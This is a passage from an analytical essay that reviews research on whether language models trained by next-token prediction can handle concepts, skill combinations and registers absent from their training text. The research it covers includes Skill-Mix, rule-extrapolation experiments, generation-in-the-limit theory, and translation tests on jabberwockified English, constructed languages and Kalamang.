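Low temperature matters because it turns the predictions into a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the others split evenly between six blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and practically always at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting where each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move, that a model needs low temperature to outperform the best player. At a temperature of 1, even a perfectly trained model only matches the players' average performance. In the actual games,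 lowering the temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and much of the gain came from a small number of positions.

Voting removes mistakes only when people make different ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. They found less variety among the moves in the games with the higher cap, which fits this explanation.

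The paper describes the effect as "just denoising of errors" and says that it provides no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. A rating of 1500 is also well within the human range. Voting can help a group play its best moves more consistently, but it can't produce a move that nobody in the group would consider.

### Combining what different writers know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this averaging "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested all three with simulated experts, who wrote sentences about a world of fictional people and places. To test denoising, they gave each of 100 experts a random 20% of the facts and made them write random errors about the rest. A model trained on these sentences answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20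 experts would agree on the right answer, while the other 80 would give many different wrong ones.

If the experts share the same misconceptions, the vote fails. A model can still do better than any of them by skill selection if people write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do about law. In these experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and the models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts.

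Skill generalization means answering a question that no expert could. For example, one expert might know which company employs a person and another might know which city that company is based in, but neither could name the city where the person's employer is based. A model with a billion weights scored 34% on questions like this, while simple guessing based on which names and relations tend to occur together would score 20%. The model's score rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate fact. Abreu and colleagues note that writing it down turns the task into an easier kind, because the model then needs only facts that some expert has stated. They also say that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery". This is a serious gap here, because a sceptic can accept the rest of the scheme and still deny that models acquire skills that none of their sources had.

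### Counting combinations of skills

The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal have a theory of how models learn to combine skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills. Under further assumptions, a model whose prediction error falls as it grows will improve at both single skills and combinations of them, including combinations that never occurred in its training text. Roughly, a model ten times larger can handle combinations of twice as many skills.

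*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. It lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each task combines $k$ randomly chosen skills with a random topic, and the model must write a text of at most $k-1$ sentences that uses all of the skills. In one four-skill task about duelling, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who says that his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground and that only uneven terrain could defeat him. These claims used a metaphor, everyday physics and a self-serving bias, and the passage also included a statistical argument about duellists.

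The case that such answers are new combinations rests on a count. After Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills, 84 remained, which allow about 406 million sets of six. With 100 topics, that makes about 41 billion possible tasks. Using a public web corpus, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that the corpus has at most 50 billion passages. If the skills occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given six skills and topic is at most

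$$0.0144^6 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.001$$

So at most about one six-skill task in a thousand has a matching passage in the corpus. GPT-4 got full marks on 8% of these tasks. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about 99% of its successes would have been on new combinations. With five skills, at most 7% of tasks have a matching passage and GPT-4 got full marks on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes would still have been on new combinations.

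These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and skills that tend to occur together would appear together in more passages than independence implies. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so a public corpus stands in for it. If the real one were ten times larger, the limit for six skills would be about 1%, still well below GPT-4's score, but the limit for five skills would be 68% and the argument would fail there. The scores come from at most 100 tasks, so a score of 8% means at most eight successes. GPT-4 graded its own answers, with spot checks by the researchers, and a task counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks.

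The six-skill result is still good evidence against the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, that a model can only shuffle stored passages. It is weaker evidence about prediction alone, because every model tested had also been trained to follow instructions.

### Which kinds of absence these arguments cover

*Connecting the Dots* covers a missing word for a known concept, since "City 50337" is a new name for Paris. The function $x + 883$ goes slightly further because it is a simple combination of known concepts. *Skill-Mix* and the questions that no single simulated expert could answer cover missing combinations more fully. The chess result covers none of the four kinds of absence, because the good moves were already common among the players and the model only chose them more consistently.

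Only Yudkowsky's argument could extend to a concept nobody can define from the text, and only if the concept helps predict what people wrote. It also has the least direct evidence, because models can become better predictors than people without acquiring such a concept.

None of the arguments directly covers a register missing from human text. GPT-4 wrote its *Skill-Mix* answers in ordinary English. A register that combined features of familiar ones might count as a new combination of skills, but following its rules for a whole page is a different task from fitting six devices into five sentences.

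## What the mathematics of next-token prediction permits

Part of the dispute about absent registers and concepts comes down to calculation, starting with how a model assigns probabilities.

### How a prompt shifts a probability

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, but that probability can be extremely small. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 2 and −8. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.39 and 0.00034, which add up to 155.8. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.000002.

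Suppose a passage in an unfamiliar register consists of a hundred tokens, each as unlikely as the one that scored −8. Its probability would be near 10<sup>−567</sup>, so in practice the model would never write it. But the scores depend on the prompt. If a description of the register in the prompt raised that token's score to about 7.2 and left the other two scores unchanged, the token's probability would be 0.9. If all hundred tokens had that probability, the passage's probability would be near 3 in 100,000. That is high for one exact passage, since there are usually many acceptable ways to write the same thing.

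A model can therefore easily give a text non-zero probability. The more important questions are whether a prompt can shift probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and whether the shift favors correct text or text that only looks similar.

### Contexts that never occur

Pretraining shapes the scores by reducing the average log loss over the $N$ tokens of the training text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it:

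$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Grouping together all the positions that have the same preceding context $c$ gives another way to write this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{c} f(c) \sum_{x} f(x \mid c)\, \log p(x \mid c)$$

Here $f(c)$ is the share of positions in the text that have context $c$, and $f(x \mid c)$ is the share of those positions where token $x$ comes next. A context that never occurs has $f(c) = 0$, so it adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model would predict there. Two models could make identical predictions throughout the training text but respond differently to a prompt in a register that nobody has used, with one continuing it correctly and the other producing irrelevant text. Their losses would be equal, and more text of the same kind would not make their losses differ.

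Something other than the loss must determine which of these behaviours a model has. A model uses the same weights for every context, so adjusting them for contexts that occur also changes its predictions for contexts that don't. How those predictions change depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a toy language in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in "aaabbb". Every string therefore follows the rules that the numbers match and that no a comes after a b. They then tested the model on prompts like "abaa", which already break the order rule and so never occur in the language. The numbers can still be made to match, in this case by adding two b's. The model made them match for 43.7% of the prompts, compared with none before training. They also gave two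 other models extra training on such prompts, one with completions that made the numbers match and one with completions that didn't. All three models reached the same test loss on ordinary strings, but they differed widely in how often they made the numbers match on prompts that broke the order rule.

In real text, many odd contexts are extremely rare rather than impossible. A mathematical result in the same paper, on in-context learning, shows that this makes little difference. In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In an idealised setting, prompts that repeat a fixed format become exponentially rarer in the training data as the number of examples grows. If each further example halved their frequency, a model could give the wrong answer to every prompt with 20 examples and add less than a millionth to its loss on a whole sequence. Reizinger and colleagues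 constructed this model mathematically, and ordinary training may never produce it. Real models do learn from examples in their prompts, so something in their design or training must favour this kind of learning.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with several kinds of network and six toy languages in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* to see how much the architecture matters. The table shows how often a network kept one rule after the prompt had broken the other. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Within each row, the three networks had similar test losses.

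| Strings in the language | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets pair up and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |

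These figures are averages of the best accuracy from each of five training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the networks did. The transformer's 7% also reflects more than a failure to extrapolate. It kept the rule for only 16% of ordinary prompts, probably because transformers have trouble telling odd numbers from even ones.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that which rules carry over depends on their simplicity. Their transformer, trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, first learned the simpler rule that the a's come before the b's, and only later that the numbers must be equal. They describe an ideal learner that gives each explanation of its data an initial weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. An explanation that takes ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. Enough data eventually outweighs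 these initial weights for contexts that occur in training, but for contexts that never occur, the initial weights still matter after any amount of training. No computer could run this learner, but it shows why more text of the same kind may not determine what a model does with an unfamiliar form.

The argument that a model must fail in a register its training never rewarded is incomplete. Without a training signal, the loss does not determine the outcome, which ranged from 7% to 100% in these experiments.

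### The variety of the training data

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) seemed to show that transformers fail outside their training data. The researchers trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers rather than text. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of a hidden function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. After training on both straight lines and sine waves, the model could identify the kind of function from the examples, and it predicted both kinds well. But its predictions were erratic for a weighted average of a line and a wave when both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range, although it handled moderately rare ones.

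Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to learn from its prompt may depend more on what its training data covers than on a general ability to extrapolate. They left open whether this applied to language. They tried a version that used tokens, as language models do, but could not get it to train properly.

Later work found that the result can depend on how varied the training tasks are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions. With little variety, the models could learn only functions like those in their training data. As the variety increased, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions, including those from regions left out of training. Similar transitions occurred with nonlinear functions. So transformers don't always fail outside their training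 range. But this doesn't show that more variety would have let the 2023 model combine lines with waves, because a linear function from an untrained region is still linear.

### Tokens that can never rank first

The output layer does impose one strict limit on single tokens. A token's score is usually the dot product of the model's final vector $h$ and a fixed vector for that token. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that a token can never be the most likely one if its fixed vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

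For example, suppose three tokens have the vectors (0, 2), (2, −1) and (−2, −1), which form a triangle, and a fourth token is inside it at (0, 0). The fourth token's score is 0 whatever $h$ is. The other three vectors add to zero, so their scores do too. Unless all three scores are zero, at least one is positive and therefore higher than the fourth token's. The fourth token's probability can never exceed 25%, and no prompt can raise that limit, because a prompt changes only $h$.

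Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method to look for such trapped words in two types of small language model. In one type, with 50 numbers in each vector, the highest probability a trapped word ever reached averaged 0.4%, compared with 23% for randomly chosen words. With 200 numbers, the averages were 40% and 51%, so the disadvantage had mostly gone. In the other type, trapped words still averaged only about 0.1% at 200 numbers.

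Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for trapped tokens, which searches for a vector $h$ that would put a given token first. They found no trapped tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, and some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all the trapped tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code to check two more transformer language models and found none. Trapped tokens become less likely as vectors get longer. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 tokens and random vectors, about 30 numbers per vector were enough to make them unlikely.

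A trapped token would also be only a minor obstacle to writing in a new register, because sampling could still select it and a model can often spell the same word with other tokens.

### Producing valid strings in an unknown language

In a different branch of mathematics, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study whether a learner can write correctly in a language that it knows only from examples. They treat this as a game and make no assumptions about probabilities. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string of its own, and it is never told whether that string is valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces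 belongs to the chosen language and has not already been revealed.

The learner can produce valid new strings without working out which language it is dealing with. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying the language is impossible for many lists of candidates. A simplified version of one proof uses whole numbers as strings. The candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer, "that integer and everything above it". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", and so on. If the learner ever stops making these guesses, the adversary can keep counting upwards, and the correct answer is the guess the learner failed to make. If the learner keeps making them, the language is all the integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. But the learner can always produce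 a valid new number by adding one to the largest number so far, because the result belongs to every candidate that is still possible.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes their method:

1. Discard every candidate that lacks a string the adversary has revealed.
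2. Go down the list and keep a candidate only if it lies entirely inside the ones already kept.
3. Produce a new string from the last candidate kept so far, looking one place further down the list each round.

This works because each candidate listed before the true language either contains all of it or lacks at least one of its strings. The adversary must eventually reveal the missing strings, which rules out the candidates that lack them. From then on, the learner keeps the true language, and every candidate it keeps further down the list lies inside the true language, so anything it produces is valid.

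The learner's valid output may cover only a small part of the true language, as *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) notes, because the candidates it keeps may be smaller and smaller parts of that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method must give up breadth to get validity, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up. In general, the learner can't tell when it has begun to succeed, but for any finite list of candidates, some number of examples, fixed in advance, is always enough.

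Later papers have found that the guarantee does not extend to every uncountable collection. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives two collections that each allow generation but whose union does not. Other work, which *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews, allows a finite number of invalid strings among the examples.

In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) removed the list of possible languages and drew examples at random from an unknown source. They proved that for every method there is some source on which, at infinitely many sample sizes, the chance of producing an invalid or repeated string is as close to 100% as one likes. Without a list, the examples give no information about which other strings are valid, because whatever string a method would produce next, some language contains all the examples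 but not that string. With a finite list, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided the source can produce every string of at least one language on the list. This holds even if the source also produces strings that belong to none of the listed languages.

The language must belong to a known family, but nobody needs to have used it before. The list could contain every language that a context-free grammar can define, including infinitely many that nobody has used. A neural network has no explicit list, but its architecture and pretraining play a similar role by making some continuations of the examples more natural than others.

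The theorem supports the optimistic view less than it may seem to, because every example in the game comes from the target language. If a register is absent from the training text, those examples would have to come from the prompt. The theorem also concerns a purpose-built algorithm with unlimited running time, and the valid strings that algorithm generates may not be useful.

### Recovering the concepts behind a text

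Producing valid strings doesn't require concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked when next-token prediction would lead a model to represent them. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic and tone, generate both a context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Each $c$ is one combination of values for all the concepts, such as "sport, excited, past tense". A perfect reader of the context could work out the probability of each combination. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's final vector $f(x)$ approximately encodes the logarithms of these probabilities:

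$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The bracket lists the log-probabilities of all the combinations, and the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every context. The training objective doesn't include the concepts, but the model's representation vector still encodes them.

The proof describes the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities in two ways. In softmax, this difference is the dot product of $f(x)$ with the difference between the tokens' vectors. The hidden concepts also determine it. One such equation for each dimension of $f(x)$ gives enough equations to solve for $f(x)$.

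The result depends on several assumptions. Training must be ideal, with enough data and a large enough network for the predictions to match the true probabilities. The vocabulary must contain enough tokens whose vectors point in different directions, which is easy to satisfy. The context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts, which is much harder to satisfy because writers often leave their intentions unclear. Finally, swapping one of the tokens used in the equations for another must barely change what a reader would infer about the concepts. This condition is awkward because the proof builds $A$ from those same small changes.

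Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 pairs of examples, each differing in a single binary concept. For each concept, they took the difference between a model's vectors for the two sides and trained a simple classifier to tell the sides apart. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each difference aligned with the classifier for its own concept and much less with the others. The results fit the theorem, but researchers already had evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, so they don't show that the theorem is the right explanation.

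The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the transformation as invertible, which would let one recover every log-probability from the vector. The full text describes it only as linear. The weaker claim is safer because thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, and a vector of a few thousand numbers can't in general keep all their probabilities separate.

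Although Liu and colleagues write about "human-interpretable" concepts, the proof does not require people to have a word for a concept or even to know about it. The difference between two diseases that doctors called by one name could be a hidden concept, if it left clear traces in their notes. The theorem therefore gives some support to the idea that prediction can uncover distinctions that no writer drew. It does not apply to concepts that had no effect on what people wrote, because the equations do not include them.

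### Whether the Novelty Horizon is a proved limit

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that there is a boundary that language models cannot cross through greater size, more data or better prompts. A task lies beyond this boundary if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, with the data represented as points in some space.
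- It requires causal reasoning that is not contained in the correlations the model learned.
- It concerns something that first became known after the date of the latest training document.

These conditions define a limit but don't prove that it exists. By definition, a task is beyond the Novelty Horizon exactly when the model cannot reliably perform it, so a proof would have to show separately that each condition leads to failure. For the convex hull, Kimuya and colleagues argue that a language model is a statistical interpolator that cannot extrapolate, but this is the claim that sceptics and optimists disagree about.

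A model can still be right outside the hull. A straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 2) correctly gives y = 200 at x = 100 if the underlying rule is doubling. New points also often fall outside the hull. If a dataset has 1,000 examples with 1,000 independent measurements each, a new example from the same source has an 86% chance of setting a record high or low on at least one measurement, which puts it outside the hull. By this condition, most routine test cases would lie beyond the horizon. The paper also doesn't specify the space in which to draw the hull, and that choice could determine whether a task falls inside or outside it.

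The causal condition has a different problem: it can't predict anything if researchers apply it only after seeing a model's results. They have to test the model to find out whether its learned probabilities contain some piece of causal reasoning. If it fails, they can place the task beyond the horizon, and if it succeeds, they can say the probabilities contained the reasoning all along.

The condition about dates holds for facts that nobody could work out in advance, such as the result of a later election. But it also covers theories, where it can fail because a theorem first proved after the training date may follow from axioms in the training text. A prompt can also supply facts from after the training date.

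Kimuya and colleagues also measured the voltage and current in a short circuit containing diodes, and had a model of the GPT-5.2 class write programs to generate similar data. When the prompt left out the experimental procedure, the model's data obeyed Ohm's law to within about 10<sup>−17</sup> ohms, which is rounding error. The real readings deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms, because each instrument adds its own noise. With the full procedure in the prompt, the model kept every voltage below 0.3 volts and so missed the range in which the diodes matter. Asking for the numbers directly, without a program, also gave unrealistic data.

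These are good reasons not to treat generated numbers as measurements. But adding separate noise to the voltage and the current would fix the first error, and nothing about next-token prediction prevents a model from writing a program that does this. The experiment also covered only one kind of model and one circuit, too little to establish a limit on language models in general.

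## Reading and translating unfamiliar kinds of language

Pretraining loss doesn't determine how a model will handle a kind of language that its training text lacked, so researchers have to test models directly. Most of these tests use translation, which lets researchers compare the model's answer with a correct one. The main weakness of these tests is that a model may have seen more of the language in training than anyone intended.

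### English with made-up content words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in English passages with made-up words. They kept small grammatical words such as "he" and "to", endings such as "-ed", and the punctuation. The sentence "He dragged a second chair", from an unpublished text, became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the passage around it, a language model translated this as "He dragged a spare chair".

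On its own, the sentence reveals little. "He" and "-ed" show that a male did something in the past, "a" shows that he did it to one countable thing, and the word order suggests that "ghanc" describes that thing. The sentence could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book.

The rest of the passage narrows the options, although most of it is nonsense too. Just before, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". People pull up chairs and then sit down, and few other objects fit. The man does something to his zawk that leaves it "plonge to hers", which could mean "next to hers". Because each made-up word replaces the same English word throughout, a good guess about "zawk" in one sentence helps with the others.

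To rule out memorised passages, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used a sports article on the day it appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it named the wrong football teams and turned years of mediocrity into "steady growth". A recent Reddit post asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as asking whether MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead.

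Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested this on a larger scale. They had GPT-5.1 translate 150 passages, split evenly between podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction. To score each translation, they used another model to convert it and the original into vectors, then measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.59. Unrelated passages of fiction also look somewhat alike on this measure, so Lupyan and Yang compared each translation with a random passage of the same genre, which gave 0.43.

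The best score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. To check how much this exposure mattered, Lupyan and Yang compared nine unpublished student essays with published texts on the same topics. The published texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

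One of the essays, about a film, scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored only 0.54. The essay's translation correctly gave the main character's name as "Chow", even though the disguised text contained only a made-up name. The model had presumably recognised the plot, since the film, unlike the essay, was not new to it.

Lupyan and Yang also varied how much of the English they left in place. Removing capital letters and numerals lowered the average similarity to 0.48, and replacing auxiliary verbs and prepositions lowered it to 0.50. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" left the average unchanged, which is surprising because the replacement hides which words recur. Some passages became unrecoverable, while others were recovered better. The similarity measure is crude in the middle of its range, where a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score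 the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details.

In a footnote, Lupyan and Yang report that models with only pretraining can't do the task, models trained to follow instructions do it badly, and only models trained to reason at length succeed. Some of the failures may come from models not following the request, but the results are still weak evidence about what next-token prediction achieves alone.

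Eryk Salvaggio criticised the first of these papers in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, published the same week. He argues that filling in likely words doesn't require thought, and that people who call models stochastic parrots already accept that the models learn the forms of language. In his view, a model transforms text but doesn't write it, because whoever writes the prompt supplies the structure and meaning.

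The point about structure matters more here than whether the models are thinking. People wrote the disguised passages in English, the researchers removed some of the information, and the right answer is also English, so the passages are not in a new register. The experiments count against the idea that models only shuffle stored passages, since no stored passage contains "dwushed". They provide much less evidence about whether a model could write in an unfamiliar form.

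### Languages that somebody invented

In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested writing as well as reading. They collected sentences in 21 constructed languages, including Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, along with their English translations, and had 12 language models translate in both directions. Five of the languages have invented vocabularies, and the rest take their words from natural languages, as Interlingua does from English and the Romance languages.

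They scored the translations with chrF++, which breaks the output and a reference translation into strings of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. If $P$ is the share of the output's pieces that occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's pieces that occur in the output, the score is

$$F = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

multiplied by 100. The formula gives more weight to $R$, so leaving things out costs more than adding them. With $P$ at 0.5 and $R$ at 0.25 the score is 28, and with the values swapped it is 42. The score ignores meaning, so a correct translation that uses different words from the reference can do badly.

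When translating from English, the ten open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) averaged 21.3 for languages with borrowed vocabularies and 9.2 for those with invented ones. When translating into English, they averaged 35.2 and 14.5. Part of this gap exists because borrowed words look like English, so a model can earn points by copying the input sentence. The table shows what remains after subtracting the score for copying. The proprietary models are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

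| Models | Vocabulary | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Invented | −1.8 | 4.5 |
| Open-weight | Borrowed | 5.9 | 20.1 |
| Proprietary | Invented | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| Proprietary | Borrowed | 22.6 | 33.8 |

When translating into the invented languages, the open-weight models scored slightly worse on average than if they had returned the English unchanged. They made the mistakes that sceptics predict, producing noise or reverting to familiar language. When asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon, one model repeated a single syllable and another gave a well-known Klingon greeting. When asked to translate "This country is small" into Interlingua, one small model answered in Latin. The two proprietary models got both sentences exactly right.

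This doesn't refute the sceptics, because the web contains Klingon. Fans have written in it for decades, and *ConlangBench* takes many of its sentences from public websites. Google and OpenAI don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check how much Klingon it contains.

Jeong and colleagues checked this for OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable training corpus. They took up to 10,000 eight-token strings from each language and counted how often each string occurred in the corpus. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, those whose strings occurred more often also had higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions. They found no such relationship among languages with invented vocabularies, but there were only five of these, and open-weight models did so badly on them that the scores varied little.

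Models seem to do better with a language when they have seen more of it and when it resembles languages they know. A model that has read a lot of Spanish and Italian can work out much of an Interlingua sentence without having seen any Interlingua, as many people can, but an invented vocabulary offers no such clues. Consistent with this explanation, adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights, more with invented vocabularies (9.8 points on average) than with borrowed ones (5.1 points).

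The researchers then fine-tuned the same Qwen model on eight of the languages, using a separate small add-on for each. Its scores for writing Interlingua rose steadily from 58.3 to 70.8. Klingon went from 7.9 to only 8.9 over the first 16,000 or so training tokens, then climbed to 56.5 after about a million. Quenya followed a similar path and reached 68.3. A million tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in pretraining, so an invented vocabulary does not prevent such a model from learning a language. But the model was learning from samples of each language, and the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences. The results are therefore evidence that a model can learn a new language from relatively little text, not that it can write in one it has never seen.

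### A water-moving house

One of the eight languages, Toki Pona, has only about 130 words, and its speakers combine them to describe anything that lacks its own word. Jeong and colleagues tracked how the Qwen model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels" during fine-tuning. At the start, the model left "eels" in English. After about 65,000 tokens, it wrote that "my house" had many "eel"s. After about 262,000, it wrote *tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja*, literally "my water-moving house has a rope fish".

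Toki Pona has no word for a hovercraft or an eel, but *tomo* (house), *tawa* (moving) and *telo* (water) together suggest a vehicle on water, and *kala linja* (rope fish) is a fair description of an eel. The reference translation uses the same two phrases as the model. The model may have learned them from other sentences in the training set, so we can't conclude from this one example that it invented them.

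The phrase also loses information, since a "water-moving house" could just as well be a ferry. The proprietary models' scores reflect this loss. They averaged 52.1 for writing Toki Pona but only 34.5 for translating it back into English, whereas for most of the other languages, reading was easier than writing. A small vocabulary makes an acceptable sentence easier to write but harder to interpret, because each phrase has many possible meanings. Combining words can therefore make up for a missing one, but a reader without the context may not recover the concept.

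### Translations that nobody meant to include

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, was trained on text that included millions of translated sentence pairs, although people sometimes cite translation as a skill that models picked up without being taught. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched this text for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then looked in those passages for sentences that translated each other. Only 0.34% of all passages contained such a pair, but the corpus had 780 billion tokens, so this came to more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for every language.

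Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations. They scored the models' translations into English with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt, removing the passages lowered the score of a model with one billion weights from 12.5 to 5.1, though the passages had made up only about 0.5% of its training examples. The score of a model with eight billion weights fell from 24.0 to 22.2.

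So the exposure objection correctly accounts for part of the ability, especially in small models. The larger model depended much less on the pairs. An eight-billion-weight model still scored 17.3 after the researchers removed nearly all text in other languages. However, some foreign text had slipped past their filters, and the remaining ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet.

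A poor prompt can also hide an ability. PaLM's average chrF score for translating out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 when the prompt named the target language in that language, such as "Français" instead of "French". With the English names, PaLM often answered in the wrong language. A low score in an unfamiliar language may therefore mean that the model misidentified which language to write.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

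Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so a model has had little chance to learn it in training. But it has a dictionary and a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put material from these sources into the prompts of several models. The best model scored 45.8 for translating from English into Kalamang on chrF, which is chrF++ without the word counts. A person who had learned from the same material scored 57.0.

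*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a prompt long enough for the whole grammar, later scored 59.1, and calls this better than human. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) says Gemini fell short of the human learner. The two papers may be relying on different measures, since the Gemini study also collected human ratings. Neither comparison is very firm. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the human learner provided the ratings, including those of their own translations, and that the test had only 50 short sentences in each direction.

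Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the grammar book was useful. Such a book contains both explanations of rules and translated examples, and a model might learn from the examples and ignore the rules. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the results with chrF++.

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
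| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the book's examples, which make up less than a fifth of it. The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the examples and explanations together. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, a gain that Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Across their prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations also quote Kalamang words, which may be why they helped at all. But the correlation with vocabulary doesn't rule out that the model also used the rules.

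### Whether models can use the rules

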